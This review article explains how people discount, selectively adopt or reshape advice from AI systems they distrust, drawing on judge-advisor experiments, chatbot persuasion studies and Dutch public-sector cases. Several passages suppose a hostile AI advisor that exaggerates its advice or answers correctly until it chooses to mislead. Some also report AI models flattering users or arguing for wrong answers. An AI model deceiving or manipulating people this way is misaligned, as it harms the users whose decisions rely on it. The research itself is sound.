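# How decision makers use, reshape and disguise advice from AI systems they distrust

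## What it means to distrust an advisor and still be influenced by it

People and organisations ask artificial intelligence (AI) systems for advice on everything from coursework to pretrial detention, and many do so without trusting the answer. The University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025) reports that, of more than 48,000 people surveyed in 47 countries, 66 per cent already used AI with some regularity and 46 per cent were willing to trust it. At least one respondent in five was therefore using AI without being willing to trust it. For these people, AI is a distrusted advisor, meaning a source of advice that the decision maker (the person or body with the final choice) believes to be incompetent, biased or ill-intentioned. A decision maker can overrule a distrusted advisor at any time, but it is harder to establish whether overruling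 it also removes its effect on the decision.

Suppose a city's transport committee has to close a budget gap and asks an AI system for a plan. The system proposes closing 12 of the city's 30 bus routes. No one on the committee thinks the system understands the city, and they unanimously reject the plan. A week later, they close four routes. Did the AI influence that decision?

To tell whether the rejected plan influenced the committee, we need to know how many routes it would have closed had it never seen the plan. The vote doesn't show this, and asking the members wouldn't settle it, since they may sincerely believe that they put the plan out of their minds. The number we need is the unaided baseline, which is what the same or comparable people choose when they have seen no advice. If the baseline is four, the plan made no difference to the number of closures. If it is zero, the plan accounts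 for all four. If it is seven, the plan alarmed the members into closing fewer routes, which is also influence. Residual influence is whatever difference from the baseline remains after a decision maker has rejected the advice.

Researchers can't observe the same committee deciding both with and without the AI's plan, so they estimate the plan's influence in one of two ways. They can give the same file, minus the plan, to comparable committees and compare the averages, or they can have each member write down a number before opening the plan. Comparing groups gives a cleaner measure but reveals little about any one committee. Written numbers provide a baseline for every member, though members who know that advice is coming may treat their first number as provisional.

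### Trust, acceptance and influence

Everyday talk of "relying on AI" conflates trust, acceptance and influence. Trust is an attitude. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (Pal, Duddu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a willingness to be vulnerable based on positive expectations of another's behaviour, and includes in it beliefs about competence, benevolence and integrity. Acceptance is the act of doing what the advisor recommended. Influence is the difference between what the decision maker chose and what they would have chosen without the advice. Any of the three can occur without the others.

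*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people accepted a language model's answer without trusting the model. Undergraduates answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics and probability, and then discussed five of them with the model by text message. In one group, the model argued for the wrong answer on each of the first four questions, and the screen showed the correct answer after each conversation. These participants later rated the model 2.5 out of 7 for reliability. Yet on the fifth question, where the model disagreed with whatever they had first answered, 61 per cent of them switched to the model's answer, which shows that it influenced them and did not just confirm what they already thought.

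The circumstances favoured the model, because the fifth question was one on which the participant had been least sure, nobody earned anything for being right, and the model's position was sometimes correct. When Jones and colleagues repeated the test with questions that participants had answered correctly and with high confidence, the switching rate fell to 21 per cent, which they could not statistically distinguish from chance. Low trust protected people who already had a firm answer much more than it protected people who had none.

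Pal and colleagues found trust without acceptance in interviews with eight graduate students. The students thought highly of their teaching assistants but avoided asking them anything, for fear of looking incompetent. They constantly used AI, even though they thought poorly of it. One called it "terrible at math" but the only option when stuck at two in the morning. Eight people's accounts of their own habits can't show how common this is, but they do offer a reason for it. The students trusted a source based on how accurate they thought it was, but decided whether to use it based on convenience and privacy.

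The difference between accepting advice and being influenced by it is easier to overlook. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments on when people follow AI advice, point out that a person may agree with an AI only because its view happens to match their own. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) applies this point in a model of a judge who receives an algorithm's recommendation. In every case, the judge has a default decision, which is the one they would make without the algorithm. The judge follows the algorithm with some probability and otherwise makes the default decision.

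Suppose a judge's default decision, the one made without the algorithm, would match the algorithm's recommendation in 70 per cent of cases, and the judge follows the algorithm with probability 0.2 whatever the default. The two will agree in 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.7) = 76 per cent of cases, but the algorithm will change the decision in only 0.2 × 0.3 = 6 per cent. Someone who saw only the rate of agreement in court records might well conclude that the algorithm was determining most decisions. Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, concludes that such aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

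Influence without acceptance is the committee's situation, if its baseline was anything other than four.

### Incompetence, bias and hostile intent

People distrust AI for different reasons. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (2025), a study of Reddit discussions, uses separate labels for incompetence, dishonesty (which includes bias and manipulation) and malevolence. The distinction matters because a response that suits an incompetent advisor can be wrong for a hostile one.

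Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) describe an estimate as the sum of the truth, a random error and a constant bias. An incompetent advisor is one with large random errors. Its advice is still worth something, since averaging independent estimates cancels part of the random error in each. How much it is worth depends on the size of the errors. If both parties' errors are independent and centred on the truth, the share of the final estimate that should come from the advisor is

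own error variance ÷ (own error variance + advisor's error variance),

where the variance is the average squared error. Say the advisor's typical error is twice the decision maker's. The right share is then 1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 0.2. Even this poor advisor, given a fifth of the say, lowers the decision maker's expected squared error by a fifth. So incompetence is a reason to give advice less weight, and seldom a reason to give it none.

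Biased advice calls for a correction. If a system always overstates costs by 30, a decision maker who knows this can subtract 30 and use the corrected estimate. Giving the advice less weight is a poor remedy, because at a weight of 0.2 the final estimate still includes 6 of the 30 and the decision maker loses most of the useful information in the advice. But subtracting the bias requires knowing its direction and rough size, and people who suspect bias often know neither.

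Both remedies fail against a hostile advisor, because it can tailor its advice to how the decision maker will react. If it expects the decision maker to move only a fifth of the way toward its recommendation, it can recommend five times the intended change. Doing the opposite of what it recommends is no safer. In the experiment just described, a participant who had learned from four wrong answers to reject whatever the model argued would have answered the fifth question wrongly if the model was right. The remaining defence is to keep the advice out of the decision, by deciding before reading it or by checking every claim against an independent source.

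*Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) observes that reasons for distrusting AI typically arise without negative intentions, and that any such intentions may belong to whoever instructs the system rather than to the system itself. The models that Jones and colleagues used could have answered the questions correctly, but argued for wrong answers because the researchers told them to. Participants could not tell whether the models were misleading them deliberately or making honest mistakes, which makes it harder for people to match their defences to the threat. Someone who mistakes hostility for incompetence will go on giving the advice a little weight, and a hostile advisor can exploit that.

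*Healthy Distrust in AI systems* reports that distrust makes people more alert to disinformation but also more likely to disbelieve what is true. A thesis chapter, *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, defends distrust even though participants in advice experiments would earn more if they took more advice. It argues that they bring to the laboratory habits from a world where trusting too readily can have very bad consequences.

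### The judge-advisor experiment

Most of what researchers know about how people use advice comes from one experimental design, which Sniezek and Buckley introduced in 1995. *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems* (Treffenstädt, 2017) describes the standard form. A participant, called the judge, first estimates a quantity, such as the distance between two cities, without advice. The judge then sees an advisor's estimate and makes a second estimate, which may repeat the first, copy the advice or be any other number. Many experiments have no advisor present and instead use numbers from a computer or from earlier participants.

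The design is easy to apply to AI advice. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants read a person's profile, made a yes-or-no prediction about that person and rated their confidence. They then saw an AI's prediction with an explanation, identified the features highlighted in the explanation to show that they had read it, and predicted again. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 had people decide first and then revise after seeing the AI's advice.

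The first estimate serves as each person's own unaided baseline. With numerical answers, researchers use it to compute the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a judge first estimates 40, receives advice of 100, and gives a final estimate of 52. The judge has moved 12 of the 60 points between the first estimate and the advice, so the weight on the advice is 12 ÷ 60 = 0.2. The final estimate is therefore one fifth advice and four fifths first estimate: (0.2 × 100) + (0.8 × 40) = 52. A weight of 0 means that the judge kept the first estimate, and a weight of 1 means that the judge adopted the advice.

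Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, put the usual average at 0.2 to 0.3, so the judge in the example is fairly typical. But *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025) found an average of 0.58 among contestants on a Norwegian television game show, who were playing in public for high stakes and had asked for the advice themselves.

When people choose between options, there is no distance to measure, so researchers usually use the proportion of decisions in which the final choice matched the advice, as Treffenstädt notes. This measures acceptance, and it has the weakness shown in the courtroom example. Counting only the people who switched to the advised option comes closer to measuring influence.

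### What the weight of advice leaves out

Some of the formula's problems are arithmetic. When the advice equals the first estimate, the formula divides by zero and the weight is undefined. When the two are close, small changes can produce absurd weights. For example, a judge who says 40, hears 41 and ends at 43 has a weight of 3. A judge who moves away from the advice gets a negative weight, so going from 40 down to 34 after hearing 100 gives −0.1. When the advisor is distrusted, negative weights may be the most interesting values in the data, and researchers lose them by rounding them up to zero. Rebholz (2023) proposes estimating the weights with a regression on the final estimates, which avoids dividing by the distance between the advice and the first estimate.

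A larger problem is that very different individual responses can produce the same average weight. If five people first estimate 40, receive the advice 100 and all end at 52, the average weight on the advice is 0.2. It is also 0.2 if four stay at 40 and the fifth moves to 100. Real data contain both patterns. Himmelstein and Budescu show that weights tend to bunch at 0, at 1 and somewhere in between. They therefore model advice-taking in two stages, in which people first decide whether to decline the advice, adopt it or compromise, and only those who compromise then choose how much weight to give it. When they reanalysed an earlier study in which people had preferred algorithmic to human advice, the preference came from the first stage. People were more likely to adopt the algorithm's number outright, but those who compromised did not weigh it differently from human advice. Distrust could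 likewise act at either stage, by making more people refuse the advice or by making everyone move less towards it, and the average weight alone can't show which happened.

Even a weight of 0 doesn't prove that the advice had no effect. Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, ran six experiments that varied how far the advice lay from the judge's first estimate. Judges who received advice close to their own estimate often kept that estimate but became more confident in it. Someone who is more confident in a decision may act on it sooner or defend it harder, and the weight doesn't measure either effect. A positive weight also doesn't show why the judge moved. The judge may have found the advice informative, or may have shifted toward the number just because they had seen it, which psychologists call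 anchoring.

The most serious omission is the effect of advice on which options people consider. A judge-advisor experiment fixes the question beforehand, so the advice can only shift the answer along a given scale. The transport committee had no such scale until the AI supplied one. Its members might have been weighing higher fares against a later start to the morning service before the plan arrived, but afterwards they were discussing how many routes to close. A rejected option can also change how the remaining ones look, so that four closures seem moderate beside twelve. If the members had started from zero, the committee's weight on the advice would be 4 ÷ 12, or about 0.33, but that figure would not show that fares were no longer being discussed.

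The members could have reached their four closures in several ways. They may have discounted the plan, giving it less weight than their own first opinion or than they would have given the same plan from a human consultant. They may have adopted it selectively, following it only on routes they already wanted to close. They may have reshaped it, by changing it before adopting it or by keeping a recommendation but giving different reasons for it. Or they may have laundered it, by hiding from the public that the idea came from an AI (source laundering) or by pointing to the AI to obscure their own responsibility for the closures (agency laundering).

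## How much less weight people give to AI advice they distrust

The simplest response to a distrusted AI is to give its advice less weight. Judge-advisor experiments measure how much weight people give to advice, but whether they give it too much or too little depends on how much it deserves.

### How much weight a distrusted advisor deserves

For numerical estimates, the right weight depends on how large the advisor's errors are compared with the decision maker's own. For a yes-or-no question, it depends on how often the advisor is right. Bayes' rule, the standard method of revising a probability when new evidence arrives, gives

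posterior odds = prior odds × p ÷ (1 − p),

where p is the advisor's accuracy. The odds are the probability that the recommended option is right divided by the probability that it is wrong, before the advice (prior) and after it (posterior).

Suppose a decision maker choosing between options A and B thinks that A is right with probability 0.6, which makes the prior odds 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5, and an AI recommends A. If the AI is right 80 per cent of the time, the odds rise fourfold to 6, a probability of about 0.86. If it is right half the time, the odds stay at 1.5 and the advice should get no weight. If it is right only 30 per cent of the time, the odds fall to 1.5 × 0.3 ÷ 0.7 = 0.64, a probability of about 0.39, and the decision maker should prefer B. When there are only two options, advice from an AI that is usually wrong is therefore still useful if the decision maker knows that it is usually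 wrong.

The rule assumes that the AI is equally accurate whichever option is right, and that its mistakes are unrelated to the decision maker's. If both have relied on the same misleading report, the AI's agreement adds much less evidence than the rule implies.

The rule also fails when the advisor is hostile, because p has to be the advisor's accuracy on the question at hand, and a track record gives only its average accuracy. An AI might answer 95 questions in 100 correctly and give false answers to the five that matter to whoever controls it. A decision maker who was already 60 per cent confident in one of those false answers, and applied p = 0.95, would multiply its odds by 19 and become 97 per cent confident. Checking more of the routine answers doesn't help, since they are correct and only strengthen the case for trusting the rest. The decision maker would have to know which questions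 the controller has a stake in and judge the AI's accuracy on those separately.

Often nobody knows p. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) point out in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (a DGP, or data-generating process, is whatever produces the information) that there is then no single correct way to update. It depends on what the decision maker assumes about the advisor, and the advice itself can change those assumptions. Advice that contradicts a well-founded belief should mostly reduce trust in the advisor. Say a doctor is 95 per cent sure that a patient has a certain disease, and thinks it equally likely that an AI is right nine times in ten or that it is guessing. The AI says that the patient doesn't have the disease. A guessing system would say so half the time, but a good one only 14 per cent of the time, so the doctor should cut the chance that the system is a good one from 50 per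 cent to about 22. The doctor's confidence in the diagnosis should fall only to 89 per cent.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

The idea that people give algorithms too little weight goes back at least to 1954, when the psychologist Paul Meehl described experts' scepticism when told that simple statistical formulas predicted better than they did. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested the idea in 2015, in research that popularised the term "algorithm aversion". Their participants chose between an algorithm's forecasts and a person's. Those who had seen the algorithm make mistakes became less likely to choose it, even though it was more accurate on average, and they forgave human mistakes more readily.

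Other researchers later cited this work as proof that people generally dislike algorithms. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) object in *Algorithm appreciation* that participants in that work's control conditions chose the algorithm more often than the human. They also ran a direct test, in which 202 people guessed someone's weight from a photograph, saw the same estimate of 163 pounds and guessed again. Participants gave the estimate an average weight of 0.45 when the label credited an algorithm and 0.30 when it credited earlier participants. The estimate was the average of 415 earlier guesses and only one pound off, so both groups would have been more accurate if they had moved closer to it.

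The preference for the algorithm weakened when people had to choose between its estimate and their own, and among people with forecasting expertise. National security professionals gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. People seem fairly willing to follow an algorithm they know nothing about, and less willing after they see it fail, so the findings of Logg and colleagues and Dietvorst's group don't really contradict each other. But these algorithms only supplied numbers, whereas a chatbot can also generate arguments for a wrong answer.

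### What people learn from a chatbot's mistakes

Jones and colleagues ran four experiments in the same format, including the one in which 61 per cent of participants followed an AI that had just argued for four wrong answers. The AI always disagreed with the participant on the fifth question. The researchers varied how often it was right on the first four questions and whether participants saw the correct answer after each conversation.

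Participants got this feedback in Experiment 1 but not in Experiment 2. Experiment 3 randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not. Its fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the AI always had to argue for a wrong answer. In Experiment 4, adults recruited online got feedback, and some of them talked with another participant instead of the AI. The table shows how many people ended up with the AI's answer to the fifth question.

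| Experiment | Fifth question | Feedback | AI right on all of the first four | AI right on half | AI wrong on all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One they were unsure of | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | One they were unsure of | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Their surest correct answer | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 | Their surest correct answer | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4 | One they were confident about | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |

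In Experiment 3, participants who got feedback followed the AI with the perfect record 67 per cent of the time and the consistently wrong one 21 per cent. Without feedback, they followed the consistently wrong AI 48 per cent of the time and the accurate one 38 per cent, a difference small enough to be chance. Some people change their answers when asked again, whatever the advisor does. Jones and colleagues estimated this rate at about 40 per cent in Experiment 1, where people were unsure, but only about 3 per cent in Experiment 3, so almost all of the 48 per cent was due to the AI's advice.

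Even with feedback, people in Experiment 1 gave the AI more weight than its record justified. By the researchers' reading of the confidence scale, people were about 60 per cent sure of their first answer on the fifth question. An AI that has been right on two questions out of four seems no better than chance, so by Bayes' rule its disagreement should not have changed their confidence. Yet 80 per cent of people switched to its answer. Disagreement from an AI that had been wrong on all four questions should, if anything, have made people surer of their own answer.

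These participants may have had good reason to switch. Someone who recognised the advisor as a chatbot, and had previously found chatbots right nine times in ten, might add the four new errors to that record and estimate its accuracy at 9 out of 14, or 0.64. By that estimate, switching is the right choice for someone only 60 per cent sure. Participants had also heard arguments, which they could weigh separately from the AI's record. The arguments clearly had an effect, because when Experiment 3 replaced the conversation with a single line stating the answer, the consistently wrong AI persuaded 6 per cent of people instead of 21, and the accurate one 25 per cent instead of 67.

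The 67 per cent reflects misplaced trust, because the AI was wrong on the fifth question. After four correct answers, it persuaded two thirds of these students to abandon a correct answer in which they had been highly confident. In Experiment 1, when an AI with a perfect record argued for a false answer at the end, 96 per cent of people accepted it. Feedback protected people from an advisor that had already failed in front of them, but left them more exposed to one that had been right so far. A hostile advisor could exploit this by answering correctly until it wanted to mislead them.

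Experiment 4 gives some idea of how much of this is specific to AI. Across all five conversations, the AI persuaded people 83 per cent of the time and human advisors 65 per cent. Having a perfect record rather than a mixed one raised the AI's success rate on the fifth question from 55 to 90 per cent, but made no reliable difference for human advisors (45 and 51 per cent). The human advisors often didn't know enough to explain even the correct answers well, so people may not have given them credit for being right. Nobody told participants which kind of advisor they had, though 94 per cent of those talking to the AI guessed correctly.

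Trust in these experiments mostly started high and fell. Over the first four conversations of Experiment 1, the consistently wrong AI's success rate at persuading participants who disagreed with it dropped from 56 to 35 per cent. This resembles algorithm aversion, except that the AI deserved to lose trust and participants still trusted it too much.

Participants who said they enjoyed effortful thinking were harder to persuade, but those who rated themselves as experts in the subject were not. The AI also tended to be more persuasive when it flattered people in its opening message, but Jones and colleagues did not assign the flattery at random, so it may not have been the cause.

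### When the AI contradicts something people are sure of

Outside the laboratory, people seldom see the correct answer right after getting advice, so they have to notice an AI's mistakes themselves. The most obvious mistakes are those that contradict something they are already sure of.

Kovach and colleagues collected 60,252 reactions from 377 people who received AI advice. In each round, a participant looked at a photograph of a face, estimated the probability that the person was over 21, saw an AI's verdict ("more likely over 21" or "more likely under 21") and estimated the probability again. Accurate estimates earned a higher expected bonus. Participants hardly changed their estimates when the AI confirmed a near-certain belief, but when it contradicted one they changed them more than undecided participants did.

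For an advisor of known accuracy, Bayes' rule predicts the opposite: people who start out more confident should move less when contradicted. If an AI that is right 80 per cent of the time disagrees with someone, that person's confidence should fall from 0.60 to 0.27 (33 points), but from 0.95 only to 0.83 (12 points). If the AI's accuracy is unknown, the disagreement should also lower the person's opinion of the AI. Yet the pattern was the same whether or not Kovach and colleagues had told participants how accurate the AI was. One possible reason is that people overstate their certainty about a stranger's age, and the AI's disagreement prompts them to correct it.

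This can be consistent with the evidence from Jones and colleagues that confident people are harder to persuade. Someone whose confidence drops from 97 per cent to 70 has become much less sure but still gives the same answer. A count of switched answers would record no influence, even though a belief held at 70 per cent is much easier to overturn next time.

Experts may react differently. Kovach and colleagues cite Agarwal and others (2023), who modelled how radiologists combined AI predictions with their own reading of X-rays and concluded that the radiologists gave the AI too little weight.

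People who notice a mistake in an AI's advice don't necessarily treat its next piece of advice more carefully. In the second experiment by Jones and colleagues, which gave no feedback, participants felt sure about the first four questions. When the AI disagreed with them on these, it persuaded them 83 per cent of the time if it was right and 53 per cent if it was wrong, so they could partly tell bad arguments from good ones. On the fifth question, those who had dealt with the consistently wrong AI followed it as often as the others followed the accurate one. The researchers suggest that when participants resisted the AI's errors, they felt sure enough to keep their own answers but not sure enough to conclude that the AI was unreliable.

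### When people have no answer of their own

People can discount advice only if they have an opinion of their own to rely on instead. Those who have none can still decline to answer, but AI advice seems to make people much less willing to do so.

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people six questions about minor visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose details that the AI almost always got wrong, so that following it could not count as sensible delegation. Participants could always decline to answer, and they did so 36 per cent of the time without AI but 6 per cent of the time when they could consult it. In a second experiment, where all the AI advice was wrong, the rate fell from 44 to 3 per cent.

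Access to the AI also made people more confident and less accurate. In a version of the experiment that asked for confidence ratings and did not pay for accuracy, average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100, while the share of correct answers fell from 28 to 10 per cent.

Money helped a little in a later version, in which participants gained ten cents for each correct answer, lost ten for each wrong one and were reminded of this before every question. They consulted the AI on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 when no money was at stake, and gave more correct answers. But they still declined to answer only 8 per cent of the time, against 41 per cent for people who faced the same stakes without AI. The results were similar when the advice appeared automatically, as it does above many search results. Marcoccia and colleagues did not single out people who distrust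 AI, but their results suggest why low trust protected people with firm answers so much better than it protected the unsure. Sceptics with a firm answer can keep it, whereas those who are unsure may prefer any answer to none.

### What people say about an AI and what they do

People's ratings of an AI are a poor guide to how much it influences them. In Experiment 2 by Jones and colleagues, people recognised that the consistently wrong AI had made more errors than the accurate one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but still followed both about nine times in ten.

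Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, studied 240 people who had invested in shares. Participants ranked three anonymised drug companies as long-term investments, discussed them with an AI and ranked them again. The researchers rotated the AI's ranking through all six possible orders, so random changes of mind would not have brought people closer to its view on average. Participants as a group closed a little under half the gap between their first rankings and the AI's.

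People whose first ranking was further from the AI's judged its ranking less correct (a correlation of −0.23), yet they moved just as large a share of the available distance towards it. They also moved more in absolute terms (a correlation of 0.40), but much of that correlation is arithmetic, because people who start further from the AI have more room to move towards it. They doubted the AI only mildly, if at all, since the average participant rated the correctness of its ranking at about 5.4 out of 7.

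The randomised part of the study is better evidence that advice can change people's behaviour without changing how they rate the AI. For half of the participants, the AI tied the same evidence to their own circumstances, such as their job, age, income and household. Of this group, 59 per cent changed their ranking, compared with 35 per cent of the others. The tailoring had no detectable effect on how trustworthy, intelligent or correct they thought the AI was. They did report feeling more influenced, which means the tailoring worked even though they noticed the pressure. An organisation that monitored only its staff's trust ratings would have missed the change.

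People can also trust an AI more than a human advisor without giving its advice more weight. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with an AI, some with another person and some with nobody. They rated the AI as far more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors. But average donations were £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and the differences were not statistically significant. The study was too small to rule out a real difference of several pounds.

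The AI's high ratings may have had little effect on donations because it mostly went along with people's plans. It affirmed what they intended to do in 87 per cent of conversations, compared with 47 per cent for human advisors. When it named a sum, it suggested £36.70 on average, almost the same as the humans' £35.90. Yet when Maier and colleagues asked the same model to make the decision itself, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. An AI that had argued for £97 in conversation might have received worse ratings but influenced donations more.

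### Why extreme advice can move people further

How far advice moves someone depends on how much weight they give it and how far it is from their first opinion. Earlier studies, starting with one by Yaniv in 2004, found that people give advice less weight the further it is from their own opinion. These studies sorted either the distances or the weights into a few broad categories, which can hide exactly how weight changes with distance.

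Schultze and colleagues measured in finer steps how the weight people give advice changes with its distance from their own estimate. In most of their experiments, students estimated flight distances between European capitals or the calories in foods. A computer then generated advice that differed from each student's estimate by a set percentage, ranging from 5 to 75 per cent in some experiments and up to 150 per cent in others. When the advice was closest, students left their estimates unchanged about 80 per cent of the time. The weight they gave the advice rose steeply as it moved further from their estimates, peaked and then slowly declined.

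Distant advice can change an estimate more than closer advice does, even when people give it less weight. Suppose someone's first estimate is 100. Advice of 150 with a weight of 0.4 moves the estimate to 120, while advice of 250 with a weight of 0.3 moves it to 145. More extreme advice has less effect only if doubling its distance from the first estimate more than halves its weight. Across the range that Schultze and colleagues tested, people changed their estimates more the further away the advice was, although the increase began to level off in one of the larger experiments.

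Telling students that their advisor was poor did not make them discount extreme advice much more heavily than moderate advice. In one experiment, some students learned that their advisor had ranked 7th out of 100 in an earlier test, and others that theirs had ranked 78th. Students gave the low-ranked advisor's estimates about 11 percentage points less weight, and ignored them almost twice as often once the advice was moderately far from their own estimates. But the weight they gave the poor advisor barely declined as the distance grew. If people treat a distrusted AI the same way, a hostile one could offset the discount by exaggerating.

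The students believed that their advisors were people, so applying this to AI takes some inference. The stock study supports the same conclusion, because participants moved the same share of the distance wherever they started, but its rankings allowed only two degrees of disagreement. A budget proposal is also quite different from a flight distance. If a committee is inclined to close three bus routes and receives a plan to close 12, the advice is 300 per cent away from its own figure, twice the furthest that Schultze and colleagues tested. At some distance, people presumably stop moving towards a proposal and dismiss it as absurd, but these experiments did not reach it.

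## Following the advice only when it suits

A decision maker who distrusts an AI may follow its advice when it suits their beliefs or interests and set it aside when it doesn't. This selective adoption differs from discounting, which means giving all of the AI's advice less weight. Selective adoption is easy to miss because someone who does it may still follow the AI fairly often on average.

### Discounting, correcting and picking

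To detect selective adoption, researchers have to compare advice of equal quality. If an AI is as likely to be right in one kind of case as in another, a decision maker who follows it more often in the kind that suits them is adopting its advice selectively. One who discounts the AI's advice in general follows it less often in both kinds. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) quotes a Virginia judge who said of the risk scores used in sentencing, "I also don't go to psychics." A judge who consistently acted on that view would ignore the scores whether or not they were welcome.

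Expert correction means overriding a system because one has relevant information that the system lacks. A bail judge might read in the file that a defendant has threatened a witness, which the algorithm does not take into account. Experts may override the system more often in some kinds of cases because it lacks information about them, so uneven overriding doesn't prove selective adoption. But expert corrections should make decisions more accurate, and researchers can check whether the overrides did.

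Selective adoption can turn even-handed advice into unequal treatment. Suppose an AI gives wrongly harsh advice in 10 per cent of cases for each of two groups, and officials follow that advice 80 per cent of the time for one group and 50 per cent for the other. If they decide correctly whenever they reject it, 8 per cent of cases in the first group end in wrongly harsh decisions, compared with 5 per cent in the second. An audit of the AI alone would show no difference between the groups. Halving the AI's error rate would reduce these figures to 4 and 2.5 per cent, but the first group would still receive 1.6 times as many wrong decisions per case. Officials might have decided some of these cases just as harshly without the AI, so the figures show how often they accept its wrong advice, not how often it changes their decisions.

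### The school-board experiments

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested whether people follow advice more readily when it matches an ethnic stereotype. Their Dutch participants played members of a school board that had to choose which of three teachers to let go after a trial year. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 predicting the teacher's performance. Some participants read that an algorithm had produced the scores, and others read that consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95 per cent accurate.

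The researchers never gave the lowest score to the teacher with the worst written evaluation, so participants had to rely on either the score or the evaluation. Dismissing the lowest-scoring teacher counted as following the advice. In the first experiment, with 605 members of the public, 11.5 per cent followed the algorithm and 11.9 per cent followed the consultants. About four in five instead dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation.

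The second experiment, with 904 people, added a test of selective adoption. For about half of the participants, the lowest-scoring teacher had a typical Dutch surname, and for the rest she was called El Amrani, a common surname among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. Among the 792 participants of Dutch descent, 8.6 per cent (about 35 people) dismissed her when she had the Dutch name and 12.3 per cent (about 47) when she had the Moroccan one. The difference is statistically significant on the one-sided test that the researchers used for this prediction (p = 0.042), but not on the usual two-sided test (p = 0.083).

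The third experiment repeated the second with civil servants and had the opposite result. The table shows the percentage of participants of Dutch descent who dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher.

| Participants | Source of the score | Dutch name | Moroccan name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, 2020 | Algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Public, 2020 | Consultants | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Civil servants, 2021 | Algorithm | 5.9% | 2.7% |
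| Civil servants, 2021 | Consultants | 10.7% | 7.1% |

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had expected the public to be especially selective with the algorithm, because its apparent neutrality might give people licence to act on their prejudices. The second experiment did not support this. They concluded that people adopted advice selectively from both sources, since the difference between the sources could have been due to chance (p = 0.147). But the gap between the two names was 6.7 percentage points when the scores came from consultants and only 1.0 when they came from an algorithm. On its own, the algorithm half of the experiment is very weak evidence that people adopt algorithmic advice selectively.

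The design also cannot show whether the advice contributed to the gap. The teacher with the Moroccan name, El Amrani, always had the lowest score, so some participants may have been more willing to dismiss her whatever her score was. That would be discrimination, but not selective use of advice. A version without scores would have provided the baseline needed to tell the two apart.

### The childcare benefits scandal

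While Alon-Barkat and Busuioc were preparing the third experiment, a case of algorithmic discrimination became a national scandal in the Netherlands. The Dutch tax authority had used a learning algorithm to flag childcare benefit applications that seemed likely to be fraudulent, and nationality was one of the features it used. Staff reviewed the flagged applications by hand, which should have been a safeguard, but the data protection authority ruled that both the automated selection and the officials' own investigations were discriminatory. The tax authority had wrongly accused families, most of them with dual nationality, of fraud and ordered some to repay tens of thousands of euros. Parliament published a damning report in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month.

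Alon-Barkat and Busuioc see the scandal as an example of selective adoption, in which officials failed to override flags that matched a stereotype. The scandal shows that human review can let a biased recommendation through, but we would also need to know how often officials overrode flags on other families to show that they were selective.

The researchers surveyed 1,345 civil servants in February 2021. Among the 1,203 of Dutch descent, 5.0 per cent dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher when she had the Moroccan name and 8.3 per cent when she had the Dutch one (p = 0.020). The civil servants also followed the algorithm's advice less often than the consultants' advice (4.8 per cent versus 8.6 per cent).

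Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. A third of the participants mentioned it when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, the gap between the algorithm and the consultants was small enough to be due to chance (6.9 against 8.8 per cent). This supports the idea that the scandal caused the distrust of algorithms. It does less to explain why the civil servants favoured the teacher with the Moroccan name, whichever source the score came from.

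The civil servants may just have wanted to appear unprejudiced, since the scenario closely resembled the scandal and the invitation came from a panel with links to the government. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc accept this as plausible. They are more doubtful that training makes civil servants less prejudiced, since other researchers have found discrimination among professional officials. Training would also explain a gap near zero better than a reversed one. There may also have been little to explain, because the result that failed to replicate was weak to begin with.

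Even if the civil servants answered sincerely, they may still have been adopting advice selectively, because the same low score counted for less against one teacher than another, this time favouring the minority teacher. Repeating the experiment with civil servants long after the scandal, or checking real personnel decisions, would help to show whether the change was sincere and whether it lasted.

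### Advice that matches a professional's judgment

People can also favour advice that fits what they have learned on the job. *Just like I thought* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) tested this with 124 Dutch police officers, who completed 294 scenarios between them. Each scenario described a burglary, a cash machine robbery or a stabbing, and the officer had to choose between two places to wait for the fleeing suspects. A mock AI recommended one of the two. In the cash machine scenario, officers knew from experience that such robbers usually escape by motorway in fast cars, so only one location fitted their expectations.

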